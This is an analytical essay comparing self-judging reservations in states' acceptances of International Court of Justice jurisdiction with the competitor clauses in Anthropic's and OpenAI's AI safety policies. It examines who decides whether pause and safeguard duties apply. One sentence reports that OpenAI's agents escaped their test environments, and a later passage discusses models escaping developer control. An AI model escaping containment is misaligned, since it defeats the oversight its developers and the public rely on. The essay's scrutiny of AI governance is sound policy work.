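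Norway's declaration did not exclude domestic matters, but France's excluded matters "essentially within the national jurisdiction as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Norway argued mainly that the loans came under Norwegian law and so raised no question of international law. It added that it would rely on the French reservation if any doubt remained.

The International Court of Justice took up this second argument and did not examine the first. Exactly two years after France had applied, it found by twelve votes to three that it had no jurisdiction, because Norway "equally with France" could exclude disputes that Norway understood to be domestic. The court did not ask whether Norway's understanding was correct, or even plausible. Norway's own declaration was one of the most open in the system, but reciprocity allowed it to use the veto that France had written into the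 French declaration.

France might have lost anyway. Lauterpacht thought that the dispute did involve international law, but that the bondholders should have tried the Norwegian courts first. If the court had dismissed the case for that reason, France could have returned once those courts had rejected the bondholders' claims. Because the court relied on the reservation instead, France could not bring the case again under its declaration.

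The majority's reasoning troubled some judges. Lauterpacht noticed that Norway hardly mentioned the reservation after first raising it, which he attributed to a reluctance to win merely by asserting its own will. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant (translation)*, the French judge Jules Basdevant objected less to the reservation itself than to how the majority had interpreted Norway's use of it.

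Lauterpacht also feared that reciprocity would spread the practice until "illusory acceptances" covered most states with declarations, including those that had made no reservation. That somewhat overstates the danger, because a reservation affects only the pairs that include a state that made one. Norway gained a veto against France but not against Switzerland. Even so, a few reservations can affect many pairs. Ten states form 45 pairs, and if three of the states write a self-judging clause, only the 21 pairs among the other seven are free of it. The three states can therefore weaken the promise in 24 pairs, more than half of the total.

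### The United States as defendant

In Switzerland's case against the United States, both governments claimed the right to decide whether Interhandel, a Swiss holding company, was under German control. In 1942 the United States had seized most of the shares in General Aniline and Film, an American chemical company, because it believed that the German firm I.G. Farben controlled the company. Interhandel said that it owned many of the shares and had cut its ties with I.G. Farben in 1940. The Swiss authorities investigated twice and agreed, but the United States did not, and on 26 July 1948 it refused to return the shares. After nine years of litigation in American courts, Switzerland applied to the international court in October 1957.

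One of the four American objections tested the limits of reciprocity. The International Court of Justice dated the dispute to the American refusal of 26 July 1948, two days before the Swiss declaration came into force. The American declaration covered only disputes "hereafter arising", while the Swiss one set no such limit. American lawyers argued that Switzerland, as a defendant, could have borrowed the American limit and excluded disputes that arose before its own declaration took effect, so the United States should have the same protection. The court unanimously disagreed. Switzerland could have used the American limit, with the American date. "There the effect of reciprocity ends," the judges wrote, and the United States could not use a limit that Switzerland had not included in its own declaration.

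This fits a little awkwardly with the earlier judgment. In the Norwegian case the court had replaced "France" with "Norway" in the French clause, but now it would not replace the American date with the Swiss one. The difference does make practical sense, because a clause that left France as the judge would have been useless to Norway, while a borrowed date still works unchanged.

The United States also objected under the Connally amendment, announcing that it had determined the sale of the shares to be a domestic matter. It argued separately that the seizure and retention of the shares were domestic matters under international law, and it left that question to the court. The judges rejected this second argument by fourteen votes to one, because Switzerland was relying on a 1946 agreement and on the law of neutral property in wartime, which were questions of international law. The two arguments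 covered different acts, and the court applied only a provisional test, but the vote suggests that the American determination might also have failed if anyone had reviewed it.

Twelve days after Switzerland applied to the International Court of Justice, the US Supreme Court readmitted Interhandel to its lawsuit, so the company could again try to recover its shares in the American courts. The international court dismissed the case by nine votes to six because Interhandel had not exhausted those remedies. By ten votes to five, it found no need to rule on the American objection under the Connally amendment. The American agent had made this easier by calling the objection "somewhat moot", since American law forbade selling the shares during the lawsuit, but he never withdrew it.

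Sir Percy Spender, the Australian judge, saw some practical wisdom in leaving the matter alone, but concluded in *Separate Opinion of Sir Percy Spender* that silence left unanswered questions "which strike at the very roots of the Court's jurisdiction". Lauterpacht worried, more concretely, that if Interhandel lost in the American courts and Switzerland came back to the Court, the United States might sell the shares under the same clause, whatever the Court decided.

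### The United States as plaintiff

On 27 July 1955 Bulgarian fighter aircraft shot down an Israeli El Al airliner. Nine Americans were among those killed. The United States sued Bulgaria for damages in October 1957. Bulgaria replied that it considered the matter domestic and that, by reciprocity, the Connally amendment gave it the right to decide this for itself.

American lawyers first tried to narrow their own clause. In February 1960 they argued that it did not permit an arbitrary determination, so the court could at least check whether Bulgaria's was arbitrary. The argument would have been a good one for any other country, but it also allowed the court to check American determinations, and in the Swiss case the United States had told the court that no tribunal could do that.

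Bulgaria had anticipated the difficulty. In a passage that Gross translates, it objected to a plaintiff that set aside its reservation for one case, hoping to keep the reservation's benefit when it was sued "without being exposed to its drawbacks" when it sued others.

On 13 May 1960, less than three weeks before the hearings, the American agent, Eric Hager, withdrew the argument and asked the court to drop the case. In his letter, which appears in the International Court of Justice's *Correspondence*, he wrote that a determination under the clause was "an absolute bar to jurisdiction", however arbitrary, and that Bulgaria had the same rights under the clause as the United States. The United States had a policy of not making arbitrary determinations, but he said this did not change the clause's legal scope. The court removed the case from its list on 30 May.

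Besides the clause, the United States faced Bulgaria's objection that its old acceptance of the previous world court had lapsed when that court was dissolved in 1946. The court had upheld the same objection in May 1959, when it dismissed Israel's case over the same aircraft, and it might have defeated the American claim too. Even so, Hager's letter shows that the American government, when it had to choose, preferred to give up a claim over nine deaths and keep an unlimited veto over future cases against it.

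Opponents of the Connally amendment called this its "boomerang effect", and Gross counted it among their most persuasive arguments. The senators of 1946 had offered American self-restraint as the safeguard against abuse, but that restraint could not protect the United States from other countries, which had made no such promise. In this respect a self-judging clause is worst for a drafter who means to use it honestly, because that drafter will hesitate to invoke it as a defendant and will face opponents who do not hesitate.

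A state can include such a clause in its declaration and never be harmed by it. When France sued the United States in 1950 over the rights of Americans in Morocco, both states' declarations contained one. The United States let the case go ahead without invoking the clause, but said it might invoke it in future. Whether the case could proceed therefore depended entirely on the defendant's choice.

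### Lauterpacht's case that the promise is void

Lauterpacht agreed in 1957 that the court could not hear France's claim, but thought the majority had given the wrong reason. He called the French clause an "automatic reservation" because once a government invoked it, the court could only record that it had done so.

1. The court may act only as its Statute allows.
2. Article 36(6) leaves disputes about jurisdiction to the court, and the clause leaves them to the government. The court therefore cannot apply the clause.
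3. Quite apart from the Statute, a party that decides for itself whether it is bound has undertaken nothing.
4. The clause is an essential part of the declaration, so the court cannot delete it and enforce the rest.
5. Since the court can neither apply the clause nor ignore it, the whole declaration is void, and has been since the day the state filed it.

Lauterpacht rejected two arguments that the clause is compatible with Article 36(6). Some lawyers said that the court still decides, because it decides that the government has made a determination. He replied that the court merely registers the government's decision. Others said that there is no dispute to settle, since nobody denies that the government has made its determination. But the parties do dispute whether the court may hear the case, and Article 36(6) gives that question to the court. He accepted that a state may narrow its declaration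 until it covers very little, but the court must still decide whether a case falls within it.

The claim that such a party has undertaken nothing depends on this clause's breadth, since a government can call nearly any dispute domestic, and on the lack of any review. A self-judging clause about a narrow subject would leave a real obligation everywhere else, and Lauterpacht thought that Britain's national security clause might belong with the others only "to some limited extent". The argument therefore applies fully only where the party's discretion covers all or nearly all of the promise.

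Lauterpacht based his claim that the clause was essential on how governments had behaved. India and South Africa had given up existing declarations to obtain it. The rapporteur of the French parliamentary committee had assured his colleagues that the reservation safeguarded French sovereign rights in all circumstances. In the Swiss case, Lauterpacht added that the US Senate had debated whether the clause was lawful and then voted for it by a large majority. It is hard to believe that these governments would have signed without it.

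By his reasoning, a state with a void declaration can be neither a defendant nor a plaintiff under the optional clause. In 1959 he said this of the United States, which until then had assumed it was part of the optional clause system.

### Three replies

In 1957 the majority avoided ruling on whether the reservation was valid. It noted that neither France nor Norway had challenged the clause and gave effect to it "as it stands and as the Parties recognize it". Courts often decline to settle what the parties have not disputed, but Lauterpacht replied that nobody ever has a reason to dispute this clause, because the state that wrote it will not call it void and the opposing state finds it useful against that state. He was nearly right, but two years later Switzerland did challenge the clause, and the court again avoided the question. The judges may have been thinking of other governments, since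 a ruling that the clause was void would have cancelled the declarations of half a dozen states that had not been heard. Lauterpacht admitted that this concerned him too.

Another answer is that good faith limits the clause. Norway itself argued in 1956 that a government would be abusing its right if it used the clause in a case that plainly had nothing to do with domestic matters, and that the court could then go ahead regardless. Switzerland made the same argument against the United States, and the United States briefly made it against Bulgaria. On this view the promise still has some value, because the state must at least judge honestly.

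Lauterpacht had held this opinion himself in a 1953 report for the United Nations' International Law Commission, but he changed his mind while working on the French case. He now thought that a duty of good faith has legal meaning only if an impartial body can find that a state has broken it, and these governments had refused to let the court do so. To find a breach, the court would also have to examine the merits of a dispute in depth to tell an honest mistake from a dishonest one, and then tell a sovereign state that it had lied.

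Herbert Briggs, an American international lawyer whose reasoning Gross develops further, had a better version of the good-faith reply. Every state before the court has accepted the Statute, including Article 36(6), as part of the UN Charter. A declaration is a later and lesser act, and it cannot take back what the state agreed to there. So the court keeps the power to decide about its own jurisdiction, even against a clause that says otherwise. This begins with the same conflict that Lauterpacht saw, but it uses the Statute to limit the clause instead of voiding the declaration. It is a strong argument about a court with a rule like Article 36(6). A promise with no such rule behind it gets no help from it. (Later courts have reviewed some self-judged decisions for good faith, though under other treaties.)

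The remaining possibility is to cut out the offending words. Without "as determined by the United States of America", the American declaration would still exclude domestic matters, but the court would decide which matters those were. The court's president, Helge Klaestad, favoured this in the Swiss case. Lauterpacht noticed that in the Norwegian case it would, oddly, have rewarded France and defeated Norway, even though only France had written the unlawful words. Cutting the words would also hold a government to a promise that its legislature had refused to make.

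The choice matters differently to the clause's author depending on which side of the case it is on.

| What the court does with the clause | Somebody sues the author | The author sues somebody |
|---|---|---|
| Applies it as written | The author can end the case | The opponent can end the case |
| Reviews it for good faith | The author can end the case if it judges honestly | The opponent can end the case if it judges honestly |
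| Deletes the self-judging words | The court decides what is domestic | The court decides what is domestic |
| Voids the whole declaration | No case | No case |

A state that mainly worries about being sued benefits if the court applies the clause or voids the whole declaration. A state that wants to bring claims is better off if the court strikes only the clause, and it may have had little reason to include the clause at all.

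### Illusory promises

Lauterpacht supported his argument with contract law, which has long recognized that a promise binds nobody if it leaves performance entirely to the speaker's choice. A borrower makes such an illusory promise by agreeing to repay unless they decide they need the money. Lauterpacht cited Article 1174 of the French Civil Code, under which an obligation was void if it depended on a condition purely within the debtor's will. He also cited Samuel Williston's treatise on contracts for a similar result in American law.

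In common-law countries, an illusory promise can also leave the other party unbound, because a contract normally needs an exchange and that party has received nothing in return for their own promise. If Alder promises to pause "unless Alder decides otherwise", and Birch promises to pause in exchange, Birch is probably not bound either. Lauterpacht similarly claimed that the United States could not sue under its own declaration.

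But contract law is less strict than this suggests, and it had been growing more lenient. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (Supreme Court of California, 1958), a developer had agreed to buy land for a shopping centre on condition that he obtained leases "satisfactory" to him. The seller backed out and argued that the buyer had promised nothing. The court held that the contract was binding because the buyer had a duty to judge the leases honestly.

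The two kinds of case differ in the ways that mattered to Lauterpacht. The buyer's discretion covered only the leases, while "domestic matters" could cover almost anything. A Californian court could also hear evidence about whether the buyer was honestly dissatisfied, but it was disputed whether the international court could examine a state's honesty in the same way. If the buyer had reserved the right to withdraw for any reason that he alone considered good, and no court could review his judgment, the seller would presumably have won.

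A declaration with a self-judging clause is arguably still worth something, because a government has to invoke the clause in public and may be ashamed to. Lauterpacht gave this argument little weight. He observed that governments regularly contest the court's jurisdiction and nobody thinks the worse of them, and that a state willing to defend a case can agree to do so when the time comes, without a declaration. Meanwhile, a state that has made such a declaration enjoys the reputation of having accepted the court. His reply seems right about governments that have already decided to refuse. It is less convincing about an undecided government, which might let a case proceed to avoid having to call the shooting down of an airliner a domestic matter.

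### The states that gave the clause up

The court never ruled on whether these clauses were valid, but several governments removed or narrowed them. Britain removed its self-judging national security clause in November 1958. France dropped the words "as understood by the Government of the French Republic" in July 1959, two years after it lost the Norwegian case because of them. India followed that September, and Pakistan a year later. France, India and Pakistan still excluded domestic matters but no longer claimed the power to decide which matters were domestic.

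The dates suggest that the French defeat prompted these revisions, though governments revise their declarations for many reasons. Mexico, Liberia and the United States kept their clauses. Some in Washington supported repeal, but the Senate left the Connally amendment in place, and it lasted until the United States withdrew its entire declaration in the 1980s. Malawi, independent since 1964, filed its first declaration in 1966 and excluded domestic matters "as determined by the Government of Malawi".

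## What AI companies' competitor clauses say and who interprets them

Anthropic and OpenAI both have competitor clauses, which make a safety duty depend on what rival developers do. The United States wrote into its declaration that it would decide for itself which matters were domestic, but AI companies are rarely that explicit about who decides whether a clause applies, so readers often have to work it out. Usually the company decides, either because the clause depends on what the company believes or because the company has named nobody else to do so.

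### A footnote in Anthropic's early policies

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a narrow exception under which, according to GovAI, the company could loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would have decided for itself whether there was an emergency, but a competitor's release of a better model with weaker filters would hardly have qualified.

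The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much easier to use. It no longer required the rival to be a bad actor or a catastrophe to be near. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer would pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to regulate the risk if it did this. The leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so some rival would nearly always be approaching a threshold that Anthropic had just reached. The exception would then depend on whether that rival's safeguards were equivalent, and by default Anthropic would decide.

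Anthropic put all this in a footnote. At the start of the version in force from May 2025, it called the policy a public commitment and said it would hold back any potentially catastrophic model until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI writes that many readers seem to have taken the commitment as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them, although the footnote made all of its commitments conditional in principle.

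### From an exception to a trigger

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and put its terms about rivals in an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors". When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy (Anthropic, 2026).

Under the footnote, Anthropic promised strong safeguards for future models but could lower them if a rival was careless. Under Appendix A, it promises more modest safeguards and will add to them if its rivals are careful or far behind. GovAI noticed this change of baseline, which matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. The strong safeguards used to stay in place in that case, because Anthropic had to identify a careless rival before lowering them. Now the extra duties don't apply until Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic writes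 that it will often know too little to tell whether a scenario applies, and will then have to rely on its own judgement.

The appendix has three scenarios.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | "Clear" for the competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
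| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | "Strong" | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | "Strong" | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

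Anthropic is the judge in all three. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

### What makes a model "highly capable"

The first two scenarios concern only highly capable models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes cross a threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and even greater acceleration is likely to follow.

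Doubling the pace of AI progress requires more than twice the usual yearly improvement, because improvements multiply. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally improves ninefold in a year, and therefore 81-fold in two. To double its pace, it must improve 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, since the first was about a single model and the second was about where the company's research was heading.

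The decision was extremely close. In August, Anthropic had estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In the ninefold example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

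If experts with the same figures can disagree about the trigger, a company that wanted a particular answer could probably find honest-sounding reasons for it. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### A lead that lasts while Anthropic believes in it

Under the first scenario, if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it must delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

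The duty begins with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" and can end when Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead, which could happen after it hears a rumour about a rival's training run. An honest company would find the rule fairly demanding. If it still thought it 70 per cent likely that it had a significant lead, it would presumably still believe so and have to keep waiting, even though 70 per cent would not have been clear enough to start the duty. But while a company can show outsiders its evidence, they can't inspect its beliefs, so they can't tell whether its real estimate is 70 per cent or 40.

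Anthropic's exit works much like the French reservation on domestic disputes, though it covers a far narrower subject, the size of a lead. However, Anthropic also judges whether the model is highly capable, whether the evidence about competitors is clear, and whether its own safety argument is strong. The first scenario therefore comes uncomfortably close to Lauterpacht's description of a party that has undertaken nothing because it decides for itself whether it is bound. The appendix also does not require Anthropic to announce that the duty has begun or ended, so outsiders might never learn that it had applied.

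Even an honest delay cannot last long, because it uses up the lead. If Anthropic is five months ahead, its rivals keep the same pace, and Anthropic counts any lead over two months as significant, it can wait three months at most. If the safety work takes six months, Anthropic may resume with half of it unfinished. The company presumably intended this, since its argument for conditional promises is that the world becomes less safe when careless developers overtake careful ones.

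Anthropic has also not defined what counts as a lead. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", and mentioned its two consecutive profitable quarters and its coming sale of shares. But a company can lead in profits without being the only one about to build a model that automates research. Anyone trying to hold Anthropic to the first scenario would have to settle which kind of lead counts before arguing about its size.

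### One careless rival

The second scenario covers a close race between careful companies. Anthropic must then match its competitors' overall safety "as far as we can tell", and delay until it does.

The word "all" greatly weakens this promise. A single close competitor that cannot make a strong safety argument releases Anthropic from its duty under Appendix A to match the others, however careful they are. The optional clause was stronger in this respect, because a state that never filed a declaration stayed outside the system without affecting the promises among the other states.

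Suppose four rivals are close, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being able to prove it has contained the risk. The chance that all four can do so is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. With eight rivals, it falls to 17 per cent. The duty therefore becomes less likely to apply as the number of close rivals grows, which is also when competitors put the most pressure on one another.

Taken together, the first two scenarios leave a gap.

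| Who else has, or will soon have, a highly capable model? | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clearly nobody | Yes, until it has a strong safety argument or stops believing in its lead |
| Rivals that can all show they are careful | Yes, until it matches them |
| Several rivals, one of them careless | No |
| Several rivals, one of them careful but secretive | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell | No |

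The third case, a close race with a careless rival, is probably the most dangerous of the five, and neither duty to delay applies to it. The last two cases may be just as common. A rival might keep excellent safeguards secret to avoid helping attackers, which would leave Anthropic without strong evidence of them.

In November 2026, Anthropic seems to have been in the gap where neither duty to delay applied. It expected to build highly capable models, but its main rivals were at most a few months behind, so it could hardly have had clear evidence that none of them would soon do the same. Strong evidence that every close rival had contained the risk would also have been hard to find, because OpenAI had paused training twice that year after its agents escaped their test environments. Zinner reported that Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.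 When Anthropic postponed its next model at the end of the month, Amodei described the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral".

Meeting the threshold brings some duties that do not depend on what rivals do. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and to use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. It must also submit its risk report on highly capable models to an outside reviewer if it removes important information from the public version. The reviewer comments on the quality of the company's reasoning but does not decide whether a scenario in Appendix A applies.

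A further check applies if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead largely because rivals' systems would pose the risk anyway. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must then approve the risk report. The report has to explain what Anthropic knows about its rivals' capabilities and safeguards and how that influenced the decision. Anthropic must therefore at least give its reasons, which the French and American governments never had to do. But both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance, and the procedure starts only if Anthropic determines that the risk is high.

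### Copying a rival's safeguards

The third scenario, general upleveling, requires only one rival and applies to models of any capability. If the invented company Birch publishes a filter that catches twice as many requests for help with weapons, and Alder could build it at about the same cost, Alder must make a significant effort to do at least as well.

Outsiders can check this more easily than the other two, because companies publish descriptions of many of their safeguards. Alder could still argue that the filter would be more expensive for it than for Birch, perhaps because Birch designed the filter for its own chips. GovAI thinks the commitment is valuable and hopes other companies will make similar ones. The commitment should lead more companies to adopt good filters and tests, but it would do little to make them pause, since Anthropic says that it will not necessarily delay anything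 in this scenario.

### If two companies adopt Appendix A

Suppose Alder and Birch both adopt Appendix A and both have highly capable models. If neither has adequate safeguards, neither has to delay, because each company's lack of safeguards frees the other from the commitment to delay. If both have adequate safeguards and can show it, each must at least match the other's safeguards.

Either situation could continue indefinitely, and the text includes no way to end the bad one, which is a version of the waiting problem. To end it, one company has to improve its safeguards without being obliged to. If Alder goes first and Birch accepts its evidence as strong, Birch must delay until its safeguards match Alder's. That might be a decent reason for a company that doubts its rival's goodwill to invest early.

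The result is less encouraging when Alder is far ahead. Alder must delay while it works on its safety argument. Birch, which is behind, has no such duty, because Alder cannot yet make a strong argument. Birch keeps working until Alder no longer believes it has a lead, and then both may go ahead without adequate safeguards. By then, Alder has gained a few months of safety research. Alder could also honestly think its lead has gone while Birch honestly thinks it is half a year behind, and without a shared judge, nobody has to notice the contradiction.

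### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI kept the older structure, in which strong safeguards are the default and a careless rival can justify lowering them. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model of High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model of Critical capability, which could open up entirely new routes, needs them during development too. If another developer develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of danger, on four conditions:

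1. It can rigorously confirm that this has happened.
2. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI judges the first two conditions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's leadership then makes the final decision. The other two conditions are more useful to outsiders, who can see whether OpenAI has announced an adjustment and can examine whatever information it shares.

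OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the trigger as a rival's release of a high-risk system, but the clause itself also covers a system that a rival has developed and not released. This matters because anyone can test a released model, while evidence about an unreleased one may come from leaks or the rival's former employees.

The second condition makes good sense for some dangers. If a rival has already released a model that will explain how to make a biological weapon, a terrorist can use that model, so stricter filters at OpenAI prevent less harm. The argument is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control. A runaway model at one company does not make a second runaway model harmless, so OpenAI would need a different reason to relax its safeguards against losing control of its own model.

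The fourth condition prevents two companies with the same clause from driving each other's standards down, as long as they measure each other's safeguards correctly. Suppose Birch's safeguards are worth 8 out of 10, but Alder underestimates them by one point and sets its own at 7.5, half a point above its estimate of 7. Birch makes the same mistake about Alder, estimates 6.5 and moves to 7. Alder then moves to 6.5. Both companies keep lowering their safeguards while each sincerely thinks it is the more careful one. The information they have promised to share could reveal the mistake and stop this, but only if it is detailed enough for the rival to check.

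Rivals can also affect OpenAI's standards less conspicuously. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on rivals' models and public evidence of their safeguards. The four conditions do not apply to this judgement, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because dangerous models are already available, without announcing an adjustment. It promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may summarise or redact it.

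OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy regulators in California and the European Union. The company says it will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework alongside it. Under the new framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. This rule makes no exception for careless rivals, but OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable. In August 2026 the company announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, and it is unclear whether the adjustment clause remains.

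### From most to least self-judging

The table ranks the clauses by how hard it would be for an outsider to show that the company decided wrongly. The order is debatable, especially in the middle.

| Clause | What the company decides | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026: in the lead | Whether it still believes it has a significant lead | Very little |
| OpenAI, 2025: baseline risk | How much weight to give rivals' deployments | Rivals' released models and OpenAI's published reasoning |
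| Anthropic, 2024: footnote (replaced) | Whether a rival is near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Released models, but not those in development |
| Anthropic, 2026: careful competitors | Whether every close rival can make a strong safety argument | Arguments that the rivals have published |
| Anthropic, 2023: extreme emergency (replaced) | Whether there is an emergency | Probably a good deal, since an imminent catastrophe is hard to invent |
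| Anthropic, 2026: general upleveling | Whether a rival's safeguard is better and affordable | Published safeguards, but not costs |
| OpenAI, 2025: adjustment | Whether a rival lacks comparable safeguards and the overall risk stays about the same | Whether OpenAI announced the change, and the information it shared |

A clause low in the table may still be a weak promise. General upleveling is fairly easy to check but requires only effort, whereas the first scenario could require Anthropic to stop developing its best model.

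### The companies' defence and the critics' answer

Anthropic's defenders say the 2026 text is more honest. Holden Karnofsky, who led its development, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". GovAI reacted negatively at first but also came to prefer an open statement of limits. A company that keeps a strict promise with an escape clause has a reason to argue that its models add little risk even when they add a lot. If crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, the company also has a reason not to admit crossing it.

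Anthropic's behaviour in November gives this argument some support. It declared the threshold met based on models it had not yet built, instead of waiting for one that clearly qualified. It might have been slower to declare this if doing so had obliged it to stop. However, the declaration appeared in an amended share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

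The defence based on uncertainty is also partly reasonable. Nobody can specify in advance exactly what a strong safety argument will look like for a model that does not exist, or how much a company will know about its rivals, so somebody will have to use judgement. But this does not mean the judge must be the company that the delay would hurt, and Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its policy that third parties should ideally determine, for all the relevant developers, which safety arguments are adequate.

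Anthropic also points out that the appendix sets a minimum. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and it did so in November when it held back new models. Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its new limits. Amodei has also written that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This promise applies regardless of what rivals do, but whether it is triggered depends entirely on Anthropic's own beliefs.

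However, any company can be careful without a policy, so this freedom gives rivals and the public nothing to rely on. Critics also find the voluntary steps too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones. Even if self-improving AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach the critical level, an assumption he considers optimistic, the waits would total 84 days.

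Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October prospectus that it would not pace the frontier on its own, beyond admitting outside evaluators. The November delay proved him partly wrong within five weeks. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, with its AI building better AI. The first scenario in Appendix A would make Anthropic delay at that point, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

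## Changing or withdrawing the promise before it is tested

A state that regrets accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction can escape a case without a self-judging exception, by narrowing or withdrawing its declaration before the other side sues. Several states have done this over the past seventy years, and since 2017 a few have written declarations that guarantee them time to do so.

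Suppose an AI company, Alder, has promised to pause if its next model fails a safety test in August, but may withdraw on 30 days' notice. This notice period is the time between announcing a withdrawal or change and its taking effect. If Alder's researchers see in June that the model will fail, the company can withdraw then and would not have to pause in August. A six-month notice period would have kept the promise in force through the test, while with no notice period Alder could have withdrawn the day before the test.

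Some states can amend their declarations immediately, without notice, by writing to the UN Secretary-General. They have often used this power to add a tailored reservation, written to exclude a particular dispute or opponent that the state expects. The wording is usually general, so the target may be obvious only from the date.

### Portugal's power to exclude anything

In 1955 Portugal held a small territory on the Indian coast and claimed two enclaves further inland, but India would not let Portuguese officials and troops cross Indian land to reach them. Portugal accepted the court's jurisdiction on 19 December and sued India on 22 December. India learned of the suit by telegram that day, but the UN did not send it an official copy of Portugal's declaration accepting jurisdiction until 19 January.

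Portugal's declaration let it exclude "any given category or categories of disputes" at any time, effective as soon as it notified the Secretary-General. The International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Right of Passage over Indian Territory (Preliminary Objections)* (1957) lists six objections by India, the first of which was that this condition made the whole declaration void. India feared that Portugal could use it to remove a case already before the court. It also argued that other states could not know from day to day what Portugal owed them, and that Portugal had given itself a freedom that most of them lacked.

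The International Court of Justice (1957) rejected the objection by fourteen votes to three. The judges held that once a state has validly sued, the defendant cannot stop the case by changing its declaration, so a Portuguese exclusion would affect only later cases. Anyone filing a case could look up what both sides had accepted on that day. By reciprocity, any exclusion Portugal added would also limit what Portugal could sue over.

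The judges also saw "no essential difference" in certainty between Portugal's condition and the right, which many states claimed, to withdraw a declaration without notice. India itself had used that right on 7 January 1956, when it replaced its declaration with one that contained new exclusions. Portugal had sued sixteen days earlier, so the exclusions did not apply to its case.

The comparison with withdrawal is too generous to Portugal. A state that excludes one subject loses only the right to sue over that subject, so it gives up much less than a state that withdraws, which can no longer sue anybody under the optional clause. The court's answer about uncertainty also helps only a state that is about to file a case. States accept jurisdiction in advance so that others can rely on it later, and nobody can rely for long on a declaration that can be narrowed at any time.

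Under the judgment, the court looks at both declarations as they stand on the day of filing, so a plaintiff must file before the defendant narrows its declaration. Portugal did so by giving India no warning.

### Canada's fishing and pollution laws

In April 1970 the Canadian government was preparing two laws, one against pollution in the Arctic and one to manage coastal fishing zones, and it expected other states to challenge them. On 7 April it filed a new declaration that excluded disputes over its claims to control fishing or pollution off its coast. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told parliament that Canada would not litigate "vital issues where the law is either inadequate or non-existent" (quoted in Penny, 2026, *Compulsory in Name Only*). He hoped that states would soon agree on new rules and that the exclusion would be temporary.

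He was partly right. The UN's 1982 convention on the law of the sea gave coastal states wide powers over fishing up to 200 nautical miles from shore and over pollution in ice-covered waters. In a new declaration in September 1985, Canada dropped the exclusion but also stopped accepting disputes about anything that had happened before that month, so it could arguably still keep the 1970 laws out of court.

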